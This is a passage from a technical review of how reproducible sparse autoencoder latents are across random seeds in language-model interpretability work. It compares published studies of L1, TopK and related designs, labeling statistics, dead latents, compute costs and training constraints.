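These are the main settings. Gerasimov and colleagues use $k = 64$ there, and Lim and colleagues compare $k = 64$, 128 and 256 at six checkpoints between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. All four studies also cover other models:

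- Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on GPT-2, SmolLM and Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 36 times as many latents as the activation has entries. Each model had its own text collection, so comparing models also means comparing training data.
- Song and colleagues added Gemma 2 2B, where their largest SAEs have 65,536 latents.
- Gerasimov and colleagues added Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, several layers, and widths up to 65,536. Their layer-by-layer sweep of GPT-2 used 21 runs per layer.
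- Lim and colleagues repeated the $k = 64$ setting on Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M and GPT-2 small.

Token counts are a poor guide to how many updates each SAE received, because the batch sizes differ. Song and colleagues used the fewest tokens but made the most updates, about 250,000. Paulo and Belrose made about 122,000, and Gerasimov and colleagues made about as many with an eighth of the tokens. Lim and colleagues made about 30,000.

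Song and colleagues also chose their settings differently, running a sweep for each SAE design and keeping the configuration with the highest PW-MCC. Their figures show how consistent each design can be after tuning for consistency, not how consistent it is at a typical setting or at matched sparsity. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also biases the winning score upwards a little. Retraining the chosen configuration with fresh seeds would remove that bias.

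### How the number of runs changes the label "stable"

Suppose a latent has a true probability $p$ of reappearing in an independent run. If a study compares it with $N$ other runs and calls it stable when at least $c$ of them contain a match, then

$$P(\text{labelled stable}) = \sum_{j=c}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{N-j} .$$

Take $p = 0.8$. With two comparisons, both must succeed, and the probability is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. With 20 comparisons and a cutoff of 95%, at least 19 must succeed:

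$$0.8^{20} + 20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{19} \approx 0.012 + 0.058 = 0.07 .$$

So the same latent is labelled stable 64% of the time in one study and 7% of the time in the other. The table gives this probability for other values of $p$. Lim and colleagues use the two-of-two rule in most of their experiments and the four-of-four rule in one check. The last column is for the rule that Gerasimov and colleagues use in their main experiment.

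| True $p$ | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | At least 19 of 20 | At least 91 of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 41% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 66% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 74% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 98% | 99.7% |

With three runs, the label "stable" covers both latents that nearly always reappear and many that reappear only most of the time. The label "unstable" is also too broad, because Lim and colleagues apply it when neither of the other two runs contains a match, which happens a quarter of the time for a latent with $p = 0.5$. More runs separate the groups better, and the last column shows that this is possible without rejecting latents that are almost certain to reappear.

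Lim and colleagues found some evidence that extra runs make the labels cleaner. They used statistics from a single run to predict which latents are stable, and scored each statistic by the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. For the best single statistic, that chance was 0.81 with labels from three runs and 0.86 with labels from five. Part of the rise may come from the stricter labeling rule with five runs, which leaves more intermediate latents unlabeled.

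An average over the whole dictionary needs far fewer runs than an estimate of $p$ for one latent. The estimate for one latent has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, which for $p = 0.8$ is 0.28 with two comparisons, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 95. Much of that noise cancels in an average over thousands of latents. Song and colleagues have found that two or three runs are enough for a steady estimate of the mean PW-MCC. Three runs per configuration are therefore enough to rank configurations, but labeling individual latents takes about twenty.

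### Latents found in only one of nine runs

Paulo and Belrose extended their two-run comparison to nine runs, which form 36 pairs. For each run, they counted the latents with no counterpart in any other run, then averaged across runs. The share of latents found in only one run fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, about 1% ($0.58^8$) would still be unmatched after eight comparisons. The real figure is about 35%, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. A ninth SAE would still contribute about 11,500 latents, out of 32,768, that the first eight lacked, so training more SAEs is a slow way to complete an inventory of features.

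To see where the decline leads, Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to the share of latents found in only one of $n$ runs. A power law with a constant added,

$$u(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c ,$$

fitted significantly better than a power law without the constant. The constant $c$ is a floor, the share that would stay unmatched however many runs one added. The floor is less certain than the 35%, because the fit uses only the values from $n = 2$ to $n = 9$, all from the same nine SAEs.

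A latent that reappears in 5% of runs would also go unmatched in all eight comparisons about two-thirds of the time, so many of the 35% may be rare. A match must pass the encoder test too, so a latent can count as missing even if its decoder vector reappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, across 95 comparisons, and found that 10% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of runs. Their SAEs were half as wide and came from another model, so the gap between 35% and 10% has several possible causes.

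### Which published fractions are comparable

Stable fractions from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same matching test and number of comparisons. On GPT-2 small with $k = 64$, Lim and colleagues labelled 57% of latents stable and Gerasimov and colleagues labelled 52%, but the first study required a match in both of two runs and the second required a match in at least 91 of 95.

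Under the two-of-two rule of Lim and colleagues, the expected stable fraction is the average of $p^2$ over all latents, which lies between the square of the average $p$ and the average $p$ itself. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average $p$ of 0.75, so their expected stable fraction under this rule would be between 56% and 75%. Their SAEs may well be more consistent than those of Lim and colleagues, although the two studies also differ in layer, width and number of tokens.

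The average reappearance probability does not depend on the number of runs in this way. It is the share of latents expected to reappear in one further run, so the 0.75 is comparable with any two-run share that uses nearest decoder neighbours and a threshold of 0.7. It is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because their test includes the encoder. Anyone who trains many SAEs can help later readers by reporting this average alongside the stable fraction.

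Comparisons within one study are safer, but small gaps can still mislead. For TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% stable and 10% unstable latents in one table, but 45% and 8% in another for the same width. If the second table used fewer runs, that probably wouldn't explain the drop, because the 19-of-20 rule is more lenient towards latents just below the cutoff when there are fewer runs. Differences of a few points between tables are therefore weak evidence about a setting's effect.

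### What the runs and the matching cost

In *Aligned Training*, one SAE took about 13 minutes to train on 50 million tokens with a single H100, a data-centre GPU. If time grows in proportion to tokens, a run takes about 2 hours for 500 million tokens, 4 hours for 1 billion and 35 hours for 8 billion. The main settings of the four studies would then need roughly the following:

| Design | GPU-hours |
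|---|---|
| 3 runs of 500 million tokens | 7 |
| 3 runs of 1 billion tokens at each of three values of $k$ | 39 |
| 9 runs of 8 billion tokens | 310 |
| 96 runs of 1 billion tokens | 420 |

These figures are only orders of magnitude because the models, widths and batch sizes differ. They still show that training three seeds per configuration on 500 million tokens takes little compute, and that labeling every latent in every configuration of a sweep would be expensive.

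Matching can take as long as training if one compares every pair of runs. $R$ runs form $R(R-1)/2$ pairs, which is 3 for three runs, 36 for nine and 4,560 for 96. Hungarian matching takes a few hours per pair at width 65,536. Its running time grows with the cube of the width, so a pair at width 16,384 should take a few minutes. All 4,560 pairs would still take more than a week on one machine, while comparing a single anchor run with the other 95 would take a few hours. Nearest-neighbour matching, which Gerasimov and colleagues use, needs little more than one matrix multiplication per pair and takes under a second on a GPU.

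Song and colleagues recommend a second run to anyone who develops an SAE design, builds a benchmark or releases SAEs for others to use. For a one-off analysis with an established design, they think the budget may be better used for longer training or a wider search over settings, provided the write-up lists the missing consistency check as a limitation.

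## Choosing between L1-penalised ReLU, TopK and related designs

Published results conflict on which sparsity method makes SAEs agree better across seeds. Two studies found much better agreement with L1-penalised ReLU SAEs than with TopK SAEs, while a third found the reverse, also by a wide margin. The order of the training data can't explain the conflict, because all three studies kept it fixed.

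### Results that favour the L1 penalty

Early reports suggested that SAEs agree closely across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained L1-penalised ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose cite this work and a paper by Leask and colleagues as showing that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds. For Braun and colleagues, that figure may be an average similarity rather than a share of latents, because Paulo and Belrose also say it was measured with MMCS (mean max cosine similarity).

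Paulo and Belrose found less agreement across seeds than earlier work did, and they attribute the difference to the earlier SAEs' ReLU design and smaller size. Size is a doubtful explanation for the SAEs from Braun and colleagues, which started with 46,080 latents, compared with 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs. Braun and colleagues' SAEs were smaller only in their number of live latents, which was about 26,000 in one SAE with an L0 of 69.

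An L1 penalty does not guarantee agreement, though. Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which have the same ReLU and L1 penalty but are trained to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations. Their latents were not robust across seeds.

Paulo and Belrose then compared designs directly on GPT-2. ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, had a larger shared fraction than TopK SAEs, "even when controlling for the level of sparsity". They show the comparison as a chart and give no percentages in the text. For the size of the gap, the best source is Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared five designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

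| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
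| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At an L0 of just over 60, the ReLU SAE has about 50 unstable latents and the TopK SAE about 1,600. But the ReLU SAE reconstructs worse, leaving 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK.

### Results that favour TopK

Song and colleagues compared seven designs on two models. One of them, P-Anneal, starts with an L1 penalty and gradually lowers the exponent on the activations, so that the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. The table gives the highest PW-MCC each design reached and the setting that produced it, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty in designs that have one.

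| Design | Pythia 160M | Setting | Gemma 2 2B | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | $k = 20$ | 0.790 | $k = 80$ |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | $k = 20$ | 0.740 | $k = 80$ |
| Gated | 0.737 | $\lambda = 0.06$ | 0.703 | $\lambda = 0.04$ |
| Matryoshka (with BatchTopK) | 0.627 | $k = 20$ | 0.584 | $k = 80$ |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | $\lambda = 0.025$ | 0.573 | $\lambda = 0.025$ |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | target L0 of 40 | 0.741 | target L0 of 40 |
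| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.474 | $\lambda = 0.06$ | 0.572 | $\lambda = 0.03$ |

The often-quoted PW-MCC of about 0.80 is the TopK result in the first row, so it applies to only one value of $k$ on each model.

The table only partly supports Song and colleagues' claim that designs which control L0 directly beat designs with an L1 penalty. The Gated SAE has an L1 penalty, yet it beats the Matryoshka SAE on both models and the JumpReLU SAE on Pythia.

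They also ran a synthetic test in which the true features were known. They drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and built each data point from three of them, with Gaussian coefficients. They trained SAEs with 16 latents, using five seeds. After one-to-one matching, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the L1-penalised SAE. The L1 score had peaked at 0.72 earlier in training. In both designs, agreement between seeds tracked recovery of the true features.

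This result fits the paper's theoretical argument that exact $k$-sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but the test was easier for TopK, at least partly because its $k$ was set to the true number of active features. The signs of the coefficients may also have favoured TopK. Half of all Gaussian coefficients are negative, and a ReLU latent can only add its decoder vector. A ReLU SAE would therefore need 32 latents to represent 16 features in both directions, but it had only 16. The uniqueness proof assumes a TopK encoder that keeps negative values. If the TopK SAE in the synthetic test also kept them, it didn't need the extra latents.

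The low dimension also matters because two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6 after one-to-one matching, by the same reasoning that gives the chance level of MMCS. A final score of 0.63 thus means that the L1-penalised SAE had more or less failed at the task, so the result is poor evidence about SAEs that work reasonably well on a language model.

### Can the measure explain the conflict?

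Gerasimov and colleagues measure the stable share, and Song and colleagues measure average similarity. These two metrics can rank the same SAEs differently, but that isn't enough to explain the results for the ReLU design.

In the ReLU SAE with 81% stable latents, at least 95% of those latents should, on average, have a match in any one other run. That is 77% of the dictionary. Even if every match had a similarity of exactly 0.7, the threshold, and every other latent had a similarity of zero, the average would be $0.77 \times 0.7 = 0.54$. Real matches are mostly well above 0.7, so the true average on GPT-2 is probably much higher. Song and colleagues measured 0.474 on Pythia, so the ReLU SAEs in the two studies must really differ in consistency.

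One gap in this argument is that Gerasimov and colleagues match features by nearest neighbour, so near-copies within a ReLU dictionary could all count as stable by sharing one partner. They found almost no difference when they checked against one-to-one matching, but they report a single figure rather than one for each design. Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, and the L1 designs still agreed more across seeds.

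The threshold is not the cause either, since the ReLU SAE stayed the most stable at every threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

### Dead and rare latents

The explanation with the most data behind it is that latents that rarely or never activate lower the average similarity between matched latents. Song and colleagues found this in their L1-penalised and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia, which had many such latents. A dead latent's decoder vector depends mainly on its initialisation, which differs between seeds. For the L1-penalised SAE, the distribution of matched similarities had a peak at zero. The TopK SAE had very few such latents, with 16,263 of its 16,384 matched pairs activating at least once per ten million tokens in both runs.

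To see how large the effect could be, let $f$ be the share of dead latents. Then

$$\text{PW-MCC} = (1-f)\,c_{\text{live}} + f\,c_{\text{dead}},$$

where $c_{\text{live}}$ and $c_{\text{dead}}$ are the average similarities of live and dead latents. Assume that the live latents of the L1-penalised SAE agree as well as the latents of the TopK SAE, so $c_{\text{live}} = 0.818$. For dead latents, $c_{\text{dead}}$ should lie between zero and the chance level of about 0.14. Solving for a PW-MCC of 0.474 gives an $f$ between 42% and 51%. Dead latents could therefore account for the whole gap only if they made up about half of the dictionary. With a smaller share, they would explain just part of it. Computing PW-MCC for live latents alone would settle how much.

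The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had many latents stuck near their random initialisation. Such latents would almost never reappear under another seed, so they would count as unstable, and only 0.3% to 0.6% of latents were unstable.

The Gated SAE has an L1 penalty but had few dead latents in Song and colleagues' experiments. Its PW-MCC on Pythia was 0.737, much closer to TopK's score than to that of the plain L1-penalised SAE. This suggests that something other than the L1 penalty itself lowered the plain SAE's agreement on Pythia.

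We can only guess why one set of ReLU SAEs would have many dead latents and another almost none, but the two training recipes differ. Gerasimov and colleagues hold decoder vectors at unit length and use an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Song and colleagues let the lengths vary and, in the penalty, multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector. Song and colleagues also used one learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-4}$, for all seven designs. Braun and colleagues found that raising the learning rate reduces the number of live latents while barely worsening sparsity or the language model's performance. A rate that suits TopK might therefore kill latents in an L1-penalised SAE without an obvious change in the usual metrics.

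### Tuned settings and unmatched sparsity

Song and colleagues report each design at the best of six settings, while Paulo and Belrose matched sparsity between designs. Several rows in Gerasimov and colleagues' table also allow a comparison at matched sparsity.

Tuning each design separately is fair in that each gets the same opportunity, but it allows TopK to run at $k = 20$, and TopK agreement falls as $k$ rises. A comparison at $k = 64$ would have been less favourable to TopK. On GPT-2, however, the choice of sparsity can't reverse the ranking within the range that Gerasimov and colleagues tested. The less stable of their two ReLU SAEs, at an L0 of 91, has 76.4% stable latents, while the most stable TopK SAE, at $k = 32$, has 61.9%.

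On Pythia, five of the seven designs, including TopK and the L1-penalised SAE, did best at the sparsest setting in the sweep. They might do better at sparser settings, so 0.818 and 0.474 may not be the best scores these two designs can reach. It is unknown whether a heavier L1 penalty would have closed the gap or killed even more latents.

### Training budget

The L1-penalised SAEs of Song and colleagues received about twice as many updates as those of Gerasimov and colleagues, though on half as many tokens, so they were probably not undertrained. PW-MCC was still rising for some designs when training ended, most clearly for BatchTopK. This may be why BatchTopK scored about 0.05 lower than TopK in Song and colleagues' experiments, while Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no difference between the two after a billion tokens.

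Longer training could help or hurt the plain ReLU design, since its score in the synthetic test peaked and then got worse. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the number of tokens only for TopK. The training budget could therefore explain the main conflict, but no direct evidence supports this.

### The model and the site within it

Both studies that favour ReLU made the comparison on GPT-2, and the study that favours TopK used Pythia and Gemma, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the other differences between the two sides. The site is less likely to explain the disagreement, because Gerasimov and colleagues and Song and colleagues both used the residual stream, at layers 7 and 8 of two twelve-layer models. They also used the same width there, which rules out width as an explanation.

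If the model is responsible, it is probably because ReLU SAEs are much less consistent on Pythia than on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 7 of both small models and found 45% stable and 8% unstable latents on GPT-2, compared with 51% and 6% on Pythia 160M. TopK is slightly more consistent on Pythia, but the difference is far too small to overturn ReLU's 29-point lead.

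A design's rank can change with the setting. JumpReLU was near the bottom on Pythia, with a PW-MCC of 0.495, but second on Gemma, with 0.741. Song and colleagues single this out as an exception to the otherwise similar ranking on the two models. The Gemma SAEs were also four times as wide, so the model may not be the only reason for the change. TopK came first on both models.

Researchers could resolve most of this by training ReLU and TopK SAEs with the same code on both GPT-2 and Pythia, at several values of L0, and reporting the number of dead latents next to both kinds of score. At 500 million tokens per run, the experiment would take a few days on one GPU.

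Until then, it seems most likely that L1-penalised SAEs agree across seeds better than TopK SAEs when they are well trained and have few dead latents, and that the L1-penalised SAEs trained on Pythia did not meet those conditions. The evidence for the first claim comes from two studies of the same small model, and the second is inferred from the dead latents.

### Why TopK might agree less

Paulo and Belrose suggest that discontinuity may be the cause. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change in the input can push one latent out of the top $k$ and bring in another, so the output jumps. The ReLU function has no jumps. Other results count against this explanation. The outputs of JumpReLU and Gated SAEs also jump when a latent switches on, yet Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK in Paulo and Belrose's own comparison, and JumpReLU SAEs had far fewer unstable latents than TopK at the higher values of L0.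 HierarchicalTopK uses the same kind of hard cutoff as TopK, and 71.6% of its latents were stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues have a different account. They think that extra penalties and constraints reduce the number of dictionaries that are about equally good, which leaves less for the seed to decide. A small example shows how an L1 penalty can do this. Suppose that activations have two dimensions and only three values occur: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The natural dictionary has the decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Now spread the two vectors slightly further apart:

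$$d_1 = \frac{(1,\,-0.3)}{\sqrt{1.09}}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{(-0.3,\,1)}{\sqrt{1.09}} .$$

This second dictionary also reconstructs all three values perfectly, with non-negative activations. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has zero loss with either dictionary, and with many other pairs of vectors, so the starting point determines which one it learns. The L1 penalty is lower for the natural dictionary. To reconstruct $(1, 0)$, the natural dictionary needs activations that sum to 1, while the second needs 1.15 and 0.34, which sum to 1.49. For $(1, 1)$ the sums are 2 and 2.98. Training with the penalty would push towards the natural dictionary from any nearby start.

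HierarchicalTopK can break the same tie without a penalty because it must also reconstruct well with fewer than $k$ latents. Of the two dictionaries in the example, only the natural one can represent $(1, 0)$ perfectly with one latent. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as implicit regularisation. BatchTopK adds no such requirement, and on GPT-2 it agreed across seeds as much as TopK did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the hard limit on active latents is the main source of seed dependence, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch.

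The account is plausible but incomplete. At an L0 of 29, JumpReLU did not have appreciably more stable latents than TopK at $k = 32$, so its advantage depends on the sparsity level. JumpReLU also differs between the studies. Gerasimov and colleagues say that theirs includes an L1-style penalty, which may partly explain its stability. Song and colleagues instead penalise the distance between L0 and a chosen target. That could explain why JumpReLU did badly on Pythia, but its good result on Gemma would then need another explanation.

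Extra structure in the loss doesn't always seem to improve agreement across seeds. The Matryoshka SAE adds nested reconstruction targets, as HierarchicalTopK does, but it nests dictionaries rather than active latents. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it agreed less than BatchTopK, the design it is built on, by 0.14 on Pythia and 0.16 on Gemma.

### Comparing designs at equal explained variance

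The 29-point gap between ReLU and TopK is measured at equal L0, where their reconstruction quality differs. Someone who needs a certain explained variance would need to compare other rows of the table from Gerasimov and colleagues. Explained variance rises with L0 in every design, so the ReLU SAE needs more active latents to match TopK's explained variance, and its stable share falls slightly as L0 rises.

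| What is held equal | Design and L0 | TopK for comparison | Difference in stable latents | Difference in unstable latents | Active latents relative to TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 just over 60 | ReLU, 62 | $k = 64$ | +28.8 points | −9.5 points | 0.97 times |
| Explained variance near 0.86 | ReLU, 91 | $k = 32$ | +14.5 points | −4.7 points | 2.8 times |
| Explained variance near 0.88 | JumpReLU, 58 | $k = 48$ | +6.0 points | −4.6 points | 1.2 times |
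| Explained variance of 0.902 | JumpReLU, 93 | $k = 80$ | +10.3 points | −8.0 points | 1.2 times |

At nearly equal explained variance (0.856 for ReLU, 0.862 for TopK), ReLU's lead in stability is half as large. The ReLU SAE also uses 91 latents on an average token where TopK uses 32, so anyone reading the SAE's description of a token has almost three times as many latents to go through. If the two ReLU rows lie on a straight line, matching TopK's explained variance would take about eight more active latents and lower ReLU's stability by another point.

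JumpReLU offers a smaller gain in stability but needs far fewer extra active latents. At an explained variance of 0.902, it uses 13 more active latents than TopK and has a third as many unstable latents. Its six-point lead in stable share near 0.88 is less certain, because it is smaller than the difference between the two stable shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for TopK at this layer. The gap in unstable latents, 3.4% for JumpReLU against 8.0% for TopK, is easier to trust because it is large relative to the totals.

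No TopK row matches HierarchicalTopK's explained variance of 0.876. Interpolating between $k = 32$ and $k = 48$ puts a matching TopK SAE at a $k$ of about 43, with roughly 58% stable and 7% unstable latents. HierarchicalTopK has 71.6% stable and 2.8% unstable latents at an L0 of 64. Its lead of about 14 points in stable latents is similar to ReLU's, but it uses 1.5 times as many active latents as the matching TopK SAE, while ReLU uses 2.8 times as many as its own TopK match. On these figures, HierarchicalTopK offers the best trade-off between stability and sparsity in the table for someone who mainly wants stable latents, although the result comes from one SAE configuration at one layer of one model.

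No ReLU SAE in the table reaches 0.89, the level of TopK at $k = 64$. Linear extrapolation from the two ReLU rows suggests that one would reach it at an L0 of about 136, with 69% of latents stable. The L0 needed is probably higher, since each additional active latent tends to add less than the one before.

Explained variance is also a slightly unfair measure of the ReLU dictionary, because shrinkage makes part of the reconstruction error come from the activations and not from the decoder vectors. Rescaling the activations after training, with the dictionary fixed, would recover some explained variance without changing agreement between seeds. The ReLU design's true disadvantage is therefore likely to be somewhat smaller than a factor of 2.8. Gated SAEs, which are designed to avoid most of the shrinkage, would have been a useful comparison, but this table doesn't include them.

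### Whether consistency has to cost reconstruction

Gerasimov and colleagues see a clear trade-off between stability and explained variance. Song and colleagues observed no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency, though they allow that one could appear in other settings. The two statements can be reconciled because they concern different comparisons. Song and colleagues mean that designs with similar reconstruction can differ a lot in PW-MCC, as in the second row of the comparison above. Gerasimov and colleagues are describing the trend across the designs and sparsity levels in their table, where the most stable SAE has the lowest explained variance.

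The trade-off between reconstruction and stability is steeper for some designs than others. When $k$ rises from 32 to 80, TopK gains 0.040 in explained variance and its share of stable latents falls by 12 points, or 3 points for each 0.01 gained. Between the two ReLU rows, the loss is 2 points for each 0.01. JumpReLU loses much less. Between an L0 of 29 and an L0 of 93, its explained variance rises by 0.061 and its stable share falls by only 2.2 points, while its unstable share also falls by about a point. Training for very good reconstruction therefore reduces stability most with TopK, and the choice of design matters more at high L0 than at low L0.

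A dictionary can avoid the trade-off between stability and accuracy, at least for the GPT-2 layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, although a single TopK run doesn't find such a dictionary. They pooled the decoder vectors of several TopK SAEs trained from different seeds, removed near-copies, and used the 16,384 vectors that reappeared most often as the starting dictionary for a new SAE. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one and far fewer unstable latents.

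Pooling achieves this with several training runs instead of one. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that a single training objective can achieve the same result without the extra runs. Some pooled latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during further training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction a little.

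## Adding constraints to the weights or the training objective

If seeds disagree because many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, constraints that rule out some of those dictionaries should make runs agree more. Researchers have tried several such constraints, most of which can be added to an existing design such as TopK.

| Method | What it changes | Baseline | Model and width | Runs |
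|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | Fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at one | TopK, L1-penalised ReLU | Gemma 2 2B, 65K | 2 |
| Weight regularisation | Penalises large weights | TopK | Pythia 70M, 16,384 | 3 |
| Frequency groups | Limits how often each latent activates | TopK, L1 penalty | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 66K | 3 |
| Ordered latents | Ranks the latents from first to last | Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, 4,096 | 9 and 5 |
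| Whitened loss | Gives more weight to errors in low-variance directions | TopK | GPT-2 small, 16,384 | Number not given |
| Identifiable SAE | Allows negative activations and penalises overlap between latents | TopK | Pythia 160M and DINOv2, 4,096 | Several |

The runs in these comparisons had different initial weights, except in one deliberate check on ordered latents. Each row comes from one research group, and five of the six methods were tested across seeds on only one language model.

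### How a constraint can help, or only seem to

A constraint can improve agreement across seeds by ruling out some dictionaries, as the L1 penalty does in the two-dimensional example above. It can also change how training proceeds without ruling any out, for instance by keeping latents alive that would otherwise stay near their random starting directions.

Constraining the decoder does not guarantee better agreement or reconstruction. The archetypal SAE restricts the decoder heavily, yet its runs agreed less than those of plain TopK when they started from different decoders. Its reconstruction was also worse. Brzozowski and Chung measured an explained variance of 0.76 on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.94 for plain TopK, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text either.

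Some constraints raise the agreement score without making runs find the same features. A constraint can do this by holding all decoder vectors near the average activation, because vectors that share a large common component have a high cosine similarity whatever else they represent. On Pythia, the cluster centres that archetypal SAEs start from had an average pairwise cosine of 0.36. This fell to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation first. A constraint can also kill latents, which raises any score that counts only the live ones.

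### Tying the encoder to the decoder

*Aligned Training*, another paper by Brzozowski and Chung, starts with an SAE that has one latent and no biases and must reconstruct a single activation $x$ perfectly. Then $x = (e \cdot x)\,d$, where $e$ is the encoder vector and $d$ is the decoder vector. This means $x$ equals $c\,d$ for some number $c$. Substituting this gives $c\,d = c\,(e \cdot d)\,d$, so $e \cdot d = 1$.

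In trained SAEs, this dot product falls into two clusters, one near one and one near zero. Latents with a higher value were also more likely to have a close match in a second SAE, with a correlation of 0.65. Aligned training makes the dot product exactly one for every latent by computing the encoder vector from a free vector $a_i$:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i .$$

The formula shifts $a_i$ along the decoder direction so that the dot product has the required value. Gradient descent then trains $a_i$ and $d_i$ as usual, with no new setting to tune.

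The consistency test compared two SAEs trained with different seeds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k = 20$ for the TopK version. Aligned SAEs had a higher MMCS than standard ones for both TopK and ReLU, and for TopK the gap opened early and widened during training. The result appears in a chart, with no numbers in the text, so it is hard to compare with the differences between standard designs. The training runs were also short, at 50 million tokens.

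At matched L0, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed better than standard ones on both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M at all three widths tested, and aligned TopK SAEs did so in part of the range. About 20% of the latents in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead, while aligned training left almost none. A stricter rule that makes the encoder an exact copy of the decoder also reduced dead latents, but it worsened reconstruction.

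*Aligned Training* attributes the better agreement to a smaller set of reachable weights, but that explanation seems too strong. The constraint allows any dictionary, because every decoder vector has encoder vectors that satisfy it, and on Gemma it leaves all but one of each latent's 4,608 weights free. A long enough encoder vector can satisfy the constraint even when it is nearly perpendicular to the decoder vector.

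The reduction in dead latents is a more likely cause. MMCS averages over all latents, and a dead latent that stays near its random initialization will have a maximum cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in a space as large as Gemma's. Recomputing MMCS for live latents alone would show whether anything else improved.

Dead latents may explain the poor L1 results of Song and colleagues. *Aligned Training* used the same layer of Pythia 160M and the same learning rate as they did, with SAEs a quarter as wide. It found 20% dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs and about 27% with P-Anneal. Dead latents were therefore common under similar training conditions, but both shares are well below the half needed to explain the whole gap.

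### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the weights to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w \left( \|W_{\text{enc}}\|_p^p + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_p^p \right), \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2 .$$

With $p = 2$, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The decoder vectors have length one, so the decoder's part of that sum is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. In a TopK SAE, a latent that is rarely in the top $k$ gets little gradient to counteract the penalty, so its encoder vector shrinks. Its activations then become smaller, it makes the top $k$ even less often, and it can end up dead.

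They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds at layer 3 of Pythia 70M, at four values of $k$ from 40 to 320. Each run started from different weights, with each encoder vector initialized as a copy of its decoder vector. Among live latents, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the average best-match cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

This rise in the percentage of shared latents is larger, in relative terms, than the gain from any switch between standard designs, but most of it came from removing unshared latents. At $k = 40$, the penalty reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, while the number of shared latents roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

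The baseline was also unusually poor. Two random dictionaries of this size would have an average best match of a little under 0.2, so 0.32 is not far above chance. Fewer than 10% of the unregularised latents had a decoder match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues found matches for about two-thirds or more of the latents in ordinary TopK SAEs at the same layer of the same model, with half the width and $k$ of 64 or 128. Even the regularised SAEs fall short of that, with matches for about 50% of live latents. The penalty may therefore have fixed a problem that a better training recipe would have avoided.

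Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by shrinking the dictionary. Training an unregularised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they leave it to future work. Their experiments on images of handwritten digits suggest that the type of penalty matters too. The $p = 1$ penalty raised the shared fraction from 1.7% to 14.1%, whether they counted all latents or only live ones. With $p = 2$, the fraction was almost twice as high among live latents as among all latents.

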